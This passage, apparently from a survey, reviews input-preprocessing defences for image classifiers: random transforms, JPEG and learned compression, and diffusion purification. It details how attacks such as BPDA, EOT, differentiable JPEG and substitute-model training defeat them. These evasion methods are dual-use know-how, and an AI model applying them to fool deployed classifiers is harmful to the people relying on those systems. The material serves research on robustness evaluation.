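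Gao and colleagues found the same for a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With 50 gradient computations per image, PGD always caused a misclassification, whether it used 50 steps with one rotation each or ten steps with five rotations each.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, made the input far more random by combining many image changes that were weak defences individually. Their method, BaRT, has a pool of 25 transformations, including noise, blurring, colour changes, cropping and JPEG compression. It applies a random selection in random order, each with random settings. Raff and colleagues reported up to 24 times the accuracy of previous work on ImageNet under attack, and their evaluation used both BPDA and EOT.

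Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the problem lay in how the evaluation used BPDA. Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and computed gradients through these imitations. Each output pixel of such a network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away. Cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image can move its content much further, so the attacker's gradient pointed to the wrong parts of the image. BaRT also applies several transformations in a row, and one inaccurate imitation can make the gradient wrong for the whole sequence.

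Sitawarin and colleagues had to rebuild BaRT because its designers could not release their code. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using PGD and EOT with a budget of 16/255. Its clean accuracy was 88.1%.

| How the attacker computes gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Trained imitations for most transformations | 52.3% |
| Every transformation treated as the identity | 36.5% |
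| Exact gradients where they exist, trained imitations elsewhere | 25.2% |

Simply ignoring the transformations when computing gradients worked better than the trained imitations.

They then tried to build the strongest defence of this type. They started from 33 transformations, used only differentiable versions so that attackers could compute exact gradients, and searched automatically for the settings that gave the highest robust accuracy. A standard EOT attack left this defence with 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette, but a better attack reduced it to 6.3%.

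Much of the improvement came from a different loss. Standard EOT computes the cross-entropy loss for each random draw and averages the results. The new attack averages the logits over $n$ draws first, then raises the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one:

$$\max_{i \neq y} \bar z_i - \bar z_y, \qquad \bar z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(t_j(x))$$

The cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier is confident, a weakness that AutoAttack's DLR loss corrects. With two classes, a draw on which the classifier is 99.9% sure of the right answer has a weight of 0.001 in the average, while one on which it is 20% sure has a weight of 0.8. The draws on which the attack already fools the classifier therefore dominate the average, but the attacker needs to make progress on the others. The new loss gives every draw the same weight, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that its gradients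 varied less from sample to sample.

The attack also used momentum, which carries over information from earlier steps, and gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. All these parts mattered. The attack left accuracy at 51% when it used the new loss and the shortcut weighting without momentum, and at 23% when it used momentum with the ordinary loss.

These results also show that testing with an EOT attack can seriously overstate robustness. AutoAttack's version for randomised defences was even less effective, leaving accuracy at 88.6%, compared with 89.0% on unaltered images.

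The tuned defence did better on CIFAR-10, where it kept 29.9% accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. However, clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 81.1%. In the same comparison, a network trained on adversarial examples by the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.3% accuracy under attack, with clean accuracy of 81.9%.

### Why learning to ignore the changes removes the protection

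A strongly randomised defence distorts images so much that an ordinary classifier makes many more mistakes. Designers usually fix this by training the classifier on transformed images until it recognises them. Gao and colleagues argue that this training also removes the protection. A classifier $F$ is invariant to a set of transformations if

$$F(t(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ and every transformation } t$$

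If this holds exactly, any adversarial example that fools $F$ also fools the defended system, whichever transformation the defence picks.

Gao and colleagues work through the argument with a classifier that sees a single number $x$. The number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the best classifier looks only at its sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The results below are for $\sigma = 1$ and an attacker who may move $x$ by 0.5:

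| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added, same classifier | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Classifier retrained for the added number | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which counts only inputs that the system classified correctly before the attack. By that measure, the defence helps at first, but retraining and voting then remove the gain. But robust accuracy over all inputs never rises above its starting value. The defence looks better in the last column because its randomness causes errors, before any attack, on many of the inputs that were easiest to attack, and those inputs are then left out of the count.

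They found the same trade-off in a smaller version of BaRT, with up to six transformations. Training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack success rate also rose to nearly 100%.

This argument also helps explain why random resizing and padding worked against some attacks and how an attacker can defeat it. The original networks were already almost invariant to these changes on ordinary images, so clean accuracy fell little. They were not invariant on images made by the Carlini-Wagner attack, where a one-pixel change often restored the correct answer. The defence relied on this difference, which an attacker can remove by searching for perturbations that work under every pattern of resizing and padding. Xie and colleagues also tried random changes to brightness, saturation, hue and contrast, which gave much less protection. The argument would predict this, because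 the networks had seen such changes in training, but it may also be because these changes leave every pixel in place.

The trade-off does not rule out every use of randomness. Gao and colleagues suggest looking for defences whose randomness affects only adversarial inputs, or that switch at random between independent ways of solving the task. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adding randomness to a defence rarely helps unless there is a principled reason to do so. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a blog post on their findings, Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing can hinder black-box attackers who make few queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that such preprocessing may also change the model's answers on ordinary images.

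### How attackers use random resizing and padding

Attackers have adopted the same transformation to make adversarial examples transfer between models. An iterative attack on a substitute model often produces a perturbation that fits the substitute too closely. The Diverse Inputs Method reduces this by randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient computation. The perturbation then has to work at many sizes and positions, so it depends less on details that only the substitute responds to.

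Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common conditions. For the attacks below, they made adversarial examples on the network ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, then tested them on ResNet-50 itself and on 12 other systems, five of which had defences. The last column averages their results for those 12:

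| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on the other 12 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| Iterative FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| The same, with random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 45.6% |
| The same, averaging several resized copies per step | 99.9% | 65.5% |
| With momentum, shuffling and rotating blocks of the image | 99.0% | 71.9% |

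The iterative attack without momentum almost always succeeded on ResNet-50 but transferred worse than a single-step attack. This supports the original defence's premise that iterative attacks tend to fit one model too closely. Adding random resizing and padding to the attack lowered its success rate by about one percentage point on ResNet-50 and raised it by more than 12 points on the other systems.

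The gain varied between targets. Success rose from 37.4% to 57.1% on Inception-v3 and from 14.5% to 27.5% on a vision transformer, which has a very different design from ResNet-50. On an adversarially trained network, it rose only from 40.6% to 41.4%.

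## Compressing and decompressing the input

This defence applies lossy compression to each image, decompresses it and passes the result to the classifier. Lossy compression shrinks a file by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. Attackers try to keep their perturbations unnoticeable, so compression might discard those too. Unlike random resizing and padding, compression alters the fine detail of the picture without moving it around.

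### What JPEG does to one block

JPEG first separates brightness from colour, and usually stores colour at a lower resolution because people see it less sharply. It then divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. In each block, it subtracts 128 from every value $p(x,y)$ and applies the discrete cosine transform:

$$F(u,v) = \frac{C(u)\,C(v)}{4} \sum_{x=0}^{7} \sum_{y=0}^{7} \left(p(x,y) - 128\right) \cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16} \cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

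Here $C(0) = 1/\sqrt{2}$, and $C$ is 1 otherwise. The transform turns the 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, each measuring how strongly one wave pattern is present in the block. Small $u$ and $v$ correspond to broad patterns, and large $u$ and $v$ to fine ones. This step loses no information, since the inverse transform recovers the pixels.

The loss comes from rounding. JPEG divides each coefficient by a number $q$ from a quantization table and keeps only the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies by $q$ again, which gives

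$$\hat F = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(F/q)$$

A quality setting from 1 to 100 controls the step sizes in the table. At quality 75, the steps in the standard brightness table range from 5 for some broad patterns to 61 for some fine ones.

Take a block of uniform grey with the value 128, so that every coefficient is zero. An attacker might add a checkerboard, in which neighbouring pixels go up and down by turns, or a broad pattern that raises the left half and lowers the right half:

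| Perturbation | Largest coefficient | Rounding step | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 3 levels up or down | 19.7 | 50 | 0 |
| Checkerboard, 8 levels up or down | 52.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Left half 3 levels up, right half 3 levels down | 21.7 | 6 | 24 |

The weak checkerboard disappears because all its smaller coefficients also round to zero. The stronger one survives, even though its 8 levels out of 255 are only the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The broad pattern survives at 3 levels because JPEG preserves broad patterns more accurately. After decompression, each row of that block is 131, 132, 132, 130, 126, 124, 124, 125.

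An attacker can therefore get past JPEG by using broad patterns, or fine ones that are strong enough to reach the next rounding step. JPEG is still a better filter than rounding the colour values themselves, where a small perturbation always pushes some values across a threshold. In ordinary photographs, most coefficients for fine patterns are close to zero, the middle of a rounding interval, so rounding removes small changes to them.

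### Five transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared JPEG with four other ways of processing ImageNet pictures:

| Transformation | What it does | Random? |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Compresses at quality 75 | No |
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds each colour value to 3 bits, or 8 levels | No |
| Cropping and rescaling | Cuts out 30 squares of 90 × 90 pixels, enlarges each to 224 × 224 and averages the predictions | Yes |
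| Total variance minimization | Drops half the pixel values and rebuilds a smooth image from the rest | Yes |
| Quilting | Replaces each 5 × 5 patch with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches | In some tests |

Total variance minimization looks for an image $z$ that is both smooth and close to the received image $x$:

$$\min_z \; \| m \odot (z - x) \|_2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

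The mask $m$ is 1 for the values that the defence kept and 0 for the rest, so only the kept values have to match. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 100, 103, 100, 103 has a total variation of 9, while 100, 100, 103, 103 has 3. The method therefore removes fine patterns more readily than broad ones, as JPEG does. Quilting replaces every pixel with one from a clean photograph. However, it picks each patch for its similarity to the attacker's pixels, so the attacker still influences the choice.

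In the main tests, the attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know about the transformation. The classifier was a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy on clean images. Without a defence, nearly all the attacks succeeded. Cropping and rescaling kept 40% to 60% of images correctly classified, and total variance minimization and quilting kept 30% to 40%. Training the classifier on transformed images improved the results. According to Guo and colleagues, their best defences were strong because gradients could not pass through them and because they were random.

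### SHIELD

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) added randomness to JPEG compression in *SHIELD*. Their defence picks a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 at random for each 8 × 8 block. Low qualities remove more of a perturbation but also damage the picture, so the researchers retrained four copies of the classifier, one for each quality, on images compressed at that quality. The defence combines the four copies' predictions by vote.

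They tested the defence on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacks targeted the original ResNet-50 and ignored the compression:

| Defence | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Iterative FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.2% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
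| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

The second row shows that JPEG at quality 100, which hardly changes an image, undid almost every Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attack. Both attacks stop just past the boundary between two classes, so we can learn little from these columns about how much of a perturbation JPEG can remove. The FGSM attacks do not stop at the boundary, so their two columns are a harder test. Stronger compression helped against them but lowered clean accuracy by up to eight points.

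SHIELD did best in both of those columns, but the comparison favours it. The attacker had the original classifier's weights, but SHIELD uses four retrained copies, so the attack also had to transfer to new networks.

The defence is at least fast. Plain JPEG at quality 80 took 107 seconds for all 50,000 images on a desktop computer, and SHIELD's random version took 150 seconds. Total variation denoising, which is similar to the method that Guo and colleagues used, was at least 22 times slower than JPEG.

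### How attackers get through

Rounding is the only step in JPEG that blocks the gradient. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced JPEG with a differentiable approximation and attacked the approximation and the classifier together. A simple stand-in for rounding is

$$\mathrm{round}(a) + \left(a - \mathrm{round}(a)\right)^3$$

The approximation to rounding stays within 0.125 of the rounded value, and its slope rises from 0 at whole numbers to 0.75 halfway between them. An attacker can therefore tell which coefficients are close to a threshold and in which direction to push them. The attacker may not know the defender's quality setting, so Shin and Song optimised each image against several levels of compression at once. Against a model defended by JPEG, their attack succeeded up to 691 times as often as the baseline attack. Where the ratio was that high, the baseline's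 success rate cannot have been above 0.15%.

BPDA is even simpler, since it treats JPEG as the identity when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues used it against JPEG and bit-depth reduction, used EOT against cropping and rescaling, and combined the two against total variance minimization and quilting. They first reproduced Guo and colleagues' original result, in which the strongest defences kept more than 60% accuracy. Their attack then reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues considered, and made the classifier choose the attacker's target class every time.

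That budget was very small. Athalye and colleagues give it as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in their text and 0.005 in their table of results. The smaller figure is almost certainly right, because they also describe the change as 1% of the size of the image, and the colour values of a typical photograph have a root mean square of roughly 0.5. A change of 0.005 is little more than one level out of 255.

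Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, measured how much the attacker's method matters for plain JPEG. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, and ten PGD steps except in the last row:

| Attack | Accuracy with JPEG |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 60.8% |
| BPDA, treating JPEG as the identity | 10.0% |
| PGD through a differentiable version of JPEG | 5.2% |
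| BPDA, with a neural network trained to imitate JPEG | 0.24% |
| PGD through a differentiable version of JPEG, 400 steps | 0.02% |

An attacker who ignored the compression would have concluded that JPEG is a good defence. The trained imitation gave the best ten-step attack, although imitations had worked worse than the identity against BaRT. A likely reason is that JPEG leaves the content of the image in place, so a network can imitate it more easily than cropping.

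Das and colleagues discussed both BPDA and the differentiable approximation but did not test SHIELD against either. They suggested that SHIELD's extra randomness might help. An attacker could not try every combination of the four possible qualities across the roughly 1,400 blocks of a 299 × 299 image, but an EOT attack needs only a few random draws at each step. The identity is also a reasonable approximation of JPEG at all four qualities. The obvious test would be the combination of BPDA and EOT that defeated quilting.

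### ComDefend

JPEG uses fixed rules that its designers chose for human viewers. In *ComDefend*, Jia, Wei and colleagues (2018) instead trained two neural networks, one to compress images and one to rebuild them. The training used only the 50,000 clean training images of CIFAR-10, so the defence does not depend on examples of any particular attack.

A pixel in an ordinary colour image takes 24 bits, 8 for each of its three colours. The compression network has nine convolutional layers and produces 12 numbers for each pixel. A sigmoid function maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, which the defence then rounds to 0 or 1. A second network, also with nine layers, rebuilds the colour image from these 12 bits per pixel.

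During training, Jia and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 20 to the compression network's outputs before the sigmoid. Without noise, the network could store information in intermediate values such as 0.73, which rounding would destroy. Suppose the network produces 1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73. The noise has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so it makes the number negative, and flips the bit, 41% of the time. If the network produces 15 instead, the bit flips only about 0.04% of the time. The network therefore learns to produce large positive and negative numbers, which the sigmoid turns into values so close to 1 or 0 that rounding barely changes them. Jia and colleagues also expected this training to make the code less sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

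The two networks train together on a single loss:

$$L(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum \left\| \mathrm{Rec}\left(\theta_2, \mathrm{Com}(\theta_1, x) + \varphi\right) - x \right\|^2 + \lambda \left\| \mathrm{Com}(\theta_1, x) \right\|^2$$

Com is the compression network with weights $\theta_1$, Rec is the rebuilding network with weights $\theta_2$, $\varphi$ is the noise and $N$ is the number of images. The first term measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original. The second is meant to make the code use as many zeros as possible, so that it carries less information. Jia and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001, which gave the best accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images when combined with a noise variance of 20.

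They tried 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 bits and chose 12, which gave the most accurate reconstructions. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of bits, and 14 did worse than 8. Extra bits should never make a good codec less accurate, so the ranking may mostly reflect chance variation in training.

The results below are for a budget of 8/255. BIM, the basic iterative method, is essentially PGD without the random starting point.

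| Dataset and defence | No attack | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 92% | 20% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ComDefend at test time | 91% | 84% | 41% | 88% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, classifier also trained on rebuilt images | 92% | 89% | 47% | 90% | 90% |
| ImageNet, none | 76% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ComDefend at test time | 67% | 56% | 12% | 53% | 54% |

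BIM is the only one of these attacks that takes many steps without stopping at the class boundary. It was by far the most effective, reducing accuracy on ImageNet to 12%. Its success shows that a defence can have high accuracy against DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack and still be seriously weak. The tests of random resizing and padding included no attack like BIM.

These attacks also seem not to account for the defence, since Jia and colleagues describe compressing and rebuilding finished adversarial images. An attacker who knew about ComDefend could compute gradients through both networks by using BPDA for the rounding to 0 or 1, the only step that blocks them.

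Jia and colleagues argued that halving the number of bits shrinks the space an attacker can search. For a CIFAR-10 image, the number of possible codes falls from $2^{24{,}576}$ to $2^{12{,}288}$. That is still enormous, and the attacker needs only one code near the original that the classifier gets wrong.

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, included ComDefend in black-box tests of nine defences, along with BaRT and k-winners-take-all. Their adaptive attacker has some or all of the training images and can ask the defended system for labels, but cannot see its weights. The attack has three steps:

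1. Submit the training images to the defended system and record the labels it returns.
2. Train a substitute network on those labels, so that it imitates the classifier and the defence together.
3. Attack the substitute with ordinary gradient methods and submit the resulting images to the real system.

The substitute has no rounding step, so non-differentiable compression protects against this attack only by making the imitation less accurate. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. Mahmood and colleagues also varied the attacker's share of the training data from 1% to 100%, because an attacker with few images can train only a poor substitute.

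### Codecs that invent realistic detail

Newer learned codecs reopened the question of whether compression can give real robustness. Räber and colleagues argue that it can if the decompressed images look realistic. Developers train such codecs with a loss of the form

$$L = L_{\text{rate}} + \lambda D - \beta R$$

The first term is the size of the compressed file. $D$ is the distortion, or how far a rebuilt image is from its original, and $R$ is the realism, or how closely rebuilt images as a group resemble natural photographs. Low distortion and high realism conflict. If compression has removed the exact pattern of leaves on a tree, a blurred patch of green keeps the distortion low but looks unnatural. A codec with a high $\beta$ fills in plausible leaves instead. Räber and colleagues suggest that the invented detail covers the perturbation, and that the classifier works better on natural-looking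 images than on blurred ones.

They tested this on ImageNet with two codecs, MRIC and CRDR, whose realism the user can adjust. With ResNet-50 and a budget of 8/255, the strongest of several ten-step attacks gave these results:

| Codec | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 0.24% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 12.2% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 21.1% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 8.6% |
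| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 21.2% |

High realism also raises clean accuracy, which accounts for some of the gain. Realism made a difference beyond that, since among the images that CRDR and the classifier got right before the attack, 19% survived at low realism and 34% at high realism. Other factors matter too. HiFiC, another codec designed for realism, kept only 6.7%, less than MRIC with its realism turned down.

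Ten steps is a short attack for a system this complicated. Räber and colleagues also ran longer ones on CRDR, using 5,000 images and the codec's own gradients:

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Accuracy at high realism fell by almost three quarters and was still falling at 400 steps. The 21% figure therefore reflects the attacker's limited effort as much as the strength of the defence. At a budget of 4/255, CRDR kept 35.9% after ten steps, slightly more than the 33.2% of an adversarially trained network in the same comparison, but 19.2% after 400 steps. Longer attacks also weaken adversarially trained networks, but CRDR's apparent lead depended on stopping the attack early.

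Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the advantage of realistic codecs. One reason they give is that a larger budget helps the attacker, with the 400-step attack leaving only 1.3% accuracy at 16/255. They also measured how uneven the loss surface was around attacked images. Its standard deviation was 0.33 at low realism and 0.32 at high realism, so realism did not make the gradients less useful. But it was 0.05 for the classifier alone, which suggests that the codec makes gradients harder to follow at either setting. Even without masking, a better attack could lower every accuracy figure, and Räber and colleagues do not prove that a minimum share of images is safe.

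The same experiments include a clear case of masking. With a learned codec called Hyperprior, accuracy was 79.2% after a 400-step white-box attack at 8/255, the same as with no attack. When Räber and colleagues replaced the codec's gradient with random numbers, accuracy was 78.7%, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attack than noise. A ten-step attack on the classifier alone reduced accuracy to 27.2%, and BPDA with a trained imitation of the codec reduced it to 0.02%. A black-box attack was more effective than a white-box one, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

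In an earlier paper, Räber and colleagues reported promising robustness from compressing and decompressing an image several times in a row. They now attribute most of that robustness to gradient masking, because accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker computed gradients through fewer rounds than the defence used.

### Attacks on the codec itself

A learned codec is a neural network, so it is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (Liang, Pun and Lin, 2026), the attacker prepares images that a classifier classifies correctly until the codec has compressed and decompressed them. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 40 PGD steps, average accuracy after decompression was 0.4%. Other attacks on codecs ruin the decompressed image or greatly increase the file size.

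Liang and colleagues propose a repair that works because a codec's output should match its input. The system can therefore measure its own error on every image, which a classifier cannot do without the correct answer. Before storing an image, their method computes how to change the input so that the output matches the original more closely, and takes one large step in that direction. In a test against an attacker who knew about the repair and used BPDA, the method also included a classification loss, and accuracy rose to 28.1%.

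The repair makes the codec copy its input more faithfully. This doesn't address the problem JPEG and ComDefend were meant to solve, because a faithful copy of an ordinary adversarial example will still fool the classifier.

### Attacks made after compression

The compression defences above all assume that the attacker changes the image before the defender compresses it. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) reverse this order in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. Normally, the classifier $f$ receives $C(x + \delta)$, where $C$ is compression followed by decompression, and rounding may remove some of the perturbation $\delta$. In their setting, the attacker adds $\eta$ to an already compressed image, so $f$ receives $C(x) + \eta$. The codec therefore removes none of $\eta$, and the attacker does not need a gradient through it. This could happen if someone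 downloads a compressed picture from social media, alters it and submits it to a classifier that does no further compression.

Evans and colleagues claim that compression makes such attacks much stronger at the same budget. Their main example uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. They report that FGSM with a budget of 0.03 reduced accuracy to 23.4% on original images and to 8.5% on images already compressed with JPEG.

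The attack budgets for original images and for images after JPEG do not reliably match. In the paper's list of default settings, FGSM has a budget of 0.01 on original images and 0.02 after JPEG. PGD has a budget of 2/255 with five steps on original images and 0.02 with ten steps after JPEG. The second PGD budget is about two and a half times the first. The figures for the main example are also inconsistent. The results table for CIFAR-100 gives 10.0%, not 23.4%, for FGSM on original images at a budget of 0.03, and another table gives the same 10.0% for a budget of 0.06.

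Some of the mismatches are in the opposite direction. On CIFAR-10, FGSM had a budget of 0.06 on original images, but the distortion reported for the attack after JPEG implies a budget of at most about 0.03. Accuracy was still lower under the attack after JPEG, at 13.1% compared with 18.7%. However, a larger step does not always make FGSM stronger, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

One table lists equal budgets for both orders, again for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

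| FGSM budget | Attack on original images | Attack after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% |

The difference is at most four percentage points, and it shrinks as the budget grows, although Evans and colleagues describe it as growing. Compression also causes some errors without any attack. On ImageNet, JPEG at the low quality of 25 reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%. A gap of a few points could therefore come from images that the classifier gets wrong after compression even when they haven't been attacked. The same applies to their tests of six adversarially trained networks at 8/255, where compressing first lowered accuracy under PGD by 4.5 to 8.2 points. To isolate amplification, they would need to count only images that the classifier still gets right after compression alone.

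They support the claim with a mathematical argument about the robust radius $r$, the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Let $m$ be the margin, or the lead of the correct class's logit after compression. Suppose that a change of size $\|\delta\|$ in the image changes the codec's output by at most $L_C \|\delta\|$, and that the classifier then changes the margin by at most $L_f$ times that amount. Evans and colleagues conclude that $r \le m/(L_f L_C)$. Their own reasoning gives the opposite inequality. To change the answer, the perturbation has to remove the whole margin, so

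$$L_f L_C \|\delta\| \ge m \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \|\delta\| \ge \frac{m}{L_f L_C} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad r \ge \frac{m}{L_f L_C}$$

This is a lower bound. If $m$ is 2 and $L_f L_C$ is 10, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the answer, but the nearest adversarial example may be much further away. Compression that reduces the margin therefore shrinks the guaranteed distance, but not necessarily the true one. The bound is also of little use for JPEG, because rounding makes the output jump at each threshold and no finite $L_C$ applies across those jumps.

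Evans and colleagues also classified a 61 × 61 grid of altered versions around each of 100 correctly classified images, with and without JPEG compression. As the JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the classifier got fewer of these versions right and its average margin shrank. The measurement was meant to explain attacks made after compression, but the researchers altered the images before compressing them. It therefore describes the usual order instead, in which a defender compresses what an attacker has sent.

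## Rebuilding the input with a generative model

A generative model learns the statistics of natural images well enough to produce new ones. Purification uses such a model to replace each incoming image with a nearby one that is more probable under the model, and the classifier receives only the replacement. If adversarial perturbations make an image less probable, this step should remove them. Learned codecs also rebuild the image, but mainly to make a compact copy of it. Purification requires no retraining of the classifier and no examples of attacks.

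### Early purifiers

Song and colleagues proposed PixelDefend in 2018. It uses a network that predicts each colour value from the values before it. The defence goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance. Song and colleagues claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9% with BPDA. BPDA can use the identity function as a good approximation of PixelDefend because the defence can change each value only slightly.

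Defense-GAN, from the same year, relies on a generator $G$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. For each received image $x$, the defence searches for the closest picture the generator can make,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

and classifies $G(z^*)$. Athalye and colleagues used reparameterisation to find adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, but the defence's imperfect search often undid them. BPDA succeeded on 45% of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

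Energy-based purification gives each image a number $E(x)$, which is low for probable images. The defence repeatedly moves the image towards lower energy and adds a little random noise $\epsilon_k$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla E(x_k) + \tau\,\epsilon_k$$

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists 54.9% accuracy for this method on CIFAR-10 against BPDA with EOT, at a budget of 8/255. A successor called ADP, which directly learns the direction of each step, reached 70.0%.

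### How diffusion purification works

Nie and colleagues built their own purifier, DiffPure, on a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise in many small steps. DiffPure adds noise to the received image $x_a$ and then lets the model remove it. Time $t$ runs from 0, the image itself, to 1, pure noise. The defender chooses a time $t^*$ and computes

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

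where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\beta$ sets how quickly the noise builds up. The model then works back from $t^*$ to 0 in steps of size $h$:

$$\hat x(t-h) = \hat x(t) + \frac{\beta(t)h}{2}\left[\hat x(t) + 2 s_\theta(\hat x(t), t)\right] + \sqrt{\beta(t)h}\;\epsilon_t$$

The score network $s_\theta$ estimates the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Each step moves the image in that direction and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. With the usual CIFAR-10 settings of $t^* = 0.1$ and $h = 0.001$, the process takes 100 steps.

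### How much noise to add

In the standard schedule, $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20. At $t^* = 0.1$, the noise in each colour value is about five times as large as a perturbation of 8/255, but this is not enough to mask the perturbation's effect on a classifier. In the linear example with 3,072 inputs, noise of this size typically shifts the total by about 0.9, while the perturbation shifts it by 9.6, so removing the perturbation's effect depends mostly on the denoising.

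A simplified case shows how. Suppose the strength of some pattern varies across natural images with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the score network is perfect, the share of that pattern in the received image that survives on average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\alpha(t^*)}{1-\alpha(t^*)+\sigma^2\alpha(t^*)}$$

This follows from a formula that Nie and colleagues used to check their gradients. The results for a common pattern, such as part of an object's shape, and for a rare one are:

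| $t^*$ | Common pattern ($\sigma = 1$) | Rare pattern ($\sigma = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 55.6% |
| 0.1 | 89.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 39.6% | 0.2% |

If too little noise is added, over half of a perturbation that follows the rare pattern survives. Too much noise removes most of the object's own pattern along with the perturbation, and the model replaces it with plausible content that may belong to another class. Attackers can evade the defence with a perturbation that follows common patterns, because it survives to the same extent as the object.

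In DiffPure's tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ grew, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best values of $t^*$ were between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the type of attack.

Nie and colleagues also proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as noise increases. This does not guarantee that a particular image returns to its own class. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one, but the bound is loose. With the CIFAR-10 settings and colour values from −1 to 1, the bound's noise term alone is almost 27, while the perturbation has a length of at most 3.5.

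### The original results

DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack at 8/255, with clean accuracy of 89.0%. The best network of the same design that was adversarially trained without extra data kept 65.2%. DiffPure also seemed to work against several kinds of attack. In another test, it kept 70.0% under an $L_\infty$ attack, 70.9% under an $L_2$ attack and 55.0% under StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly. A network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% under the same three attacks.

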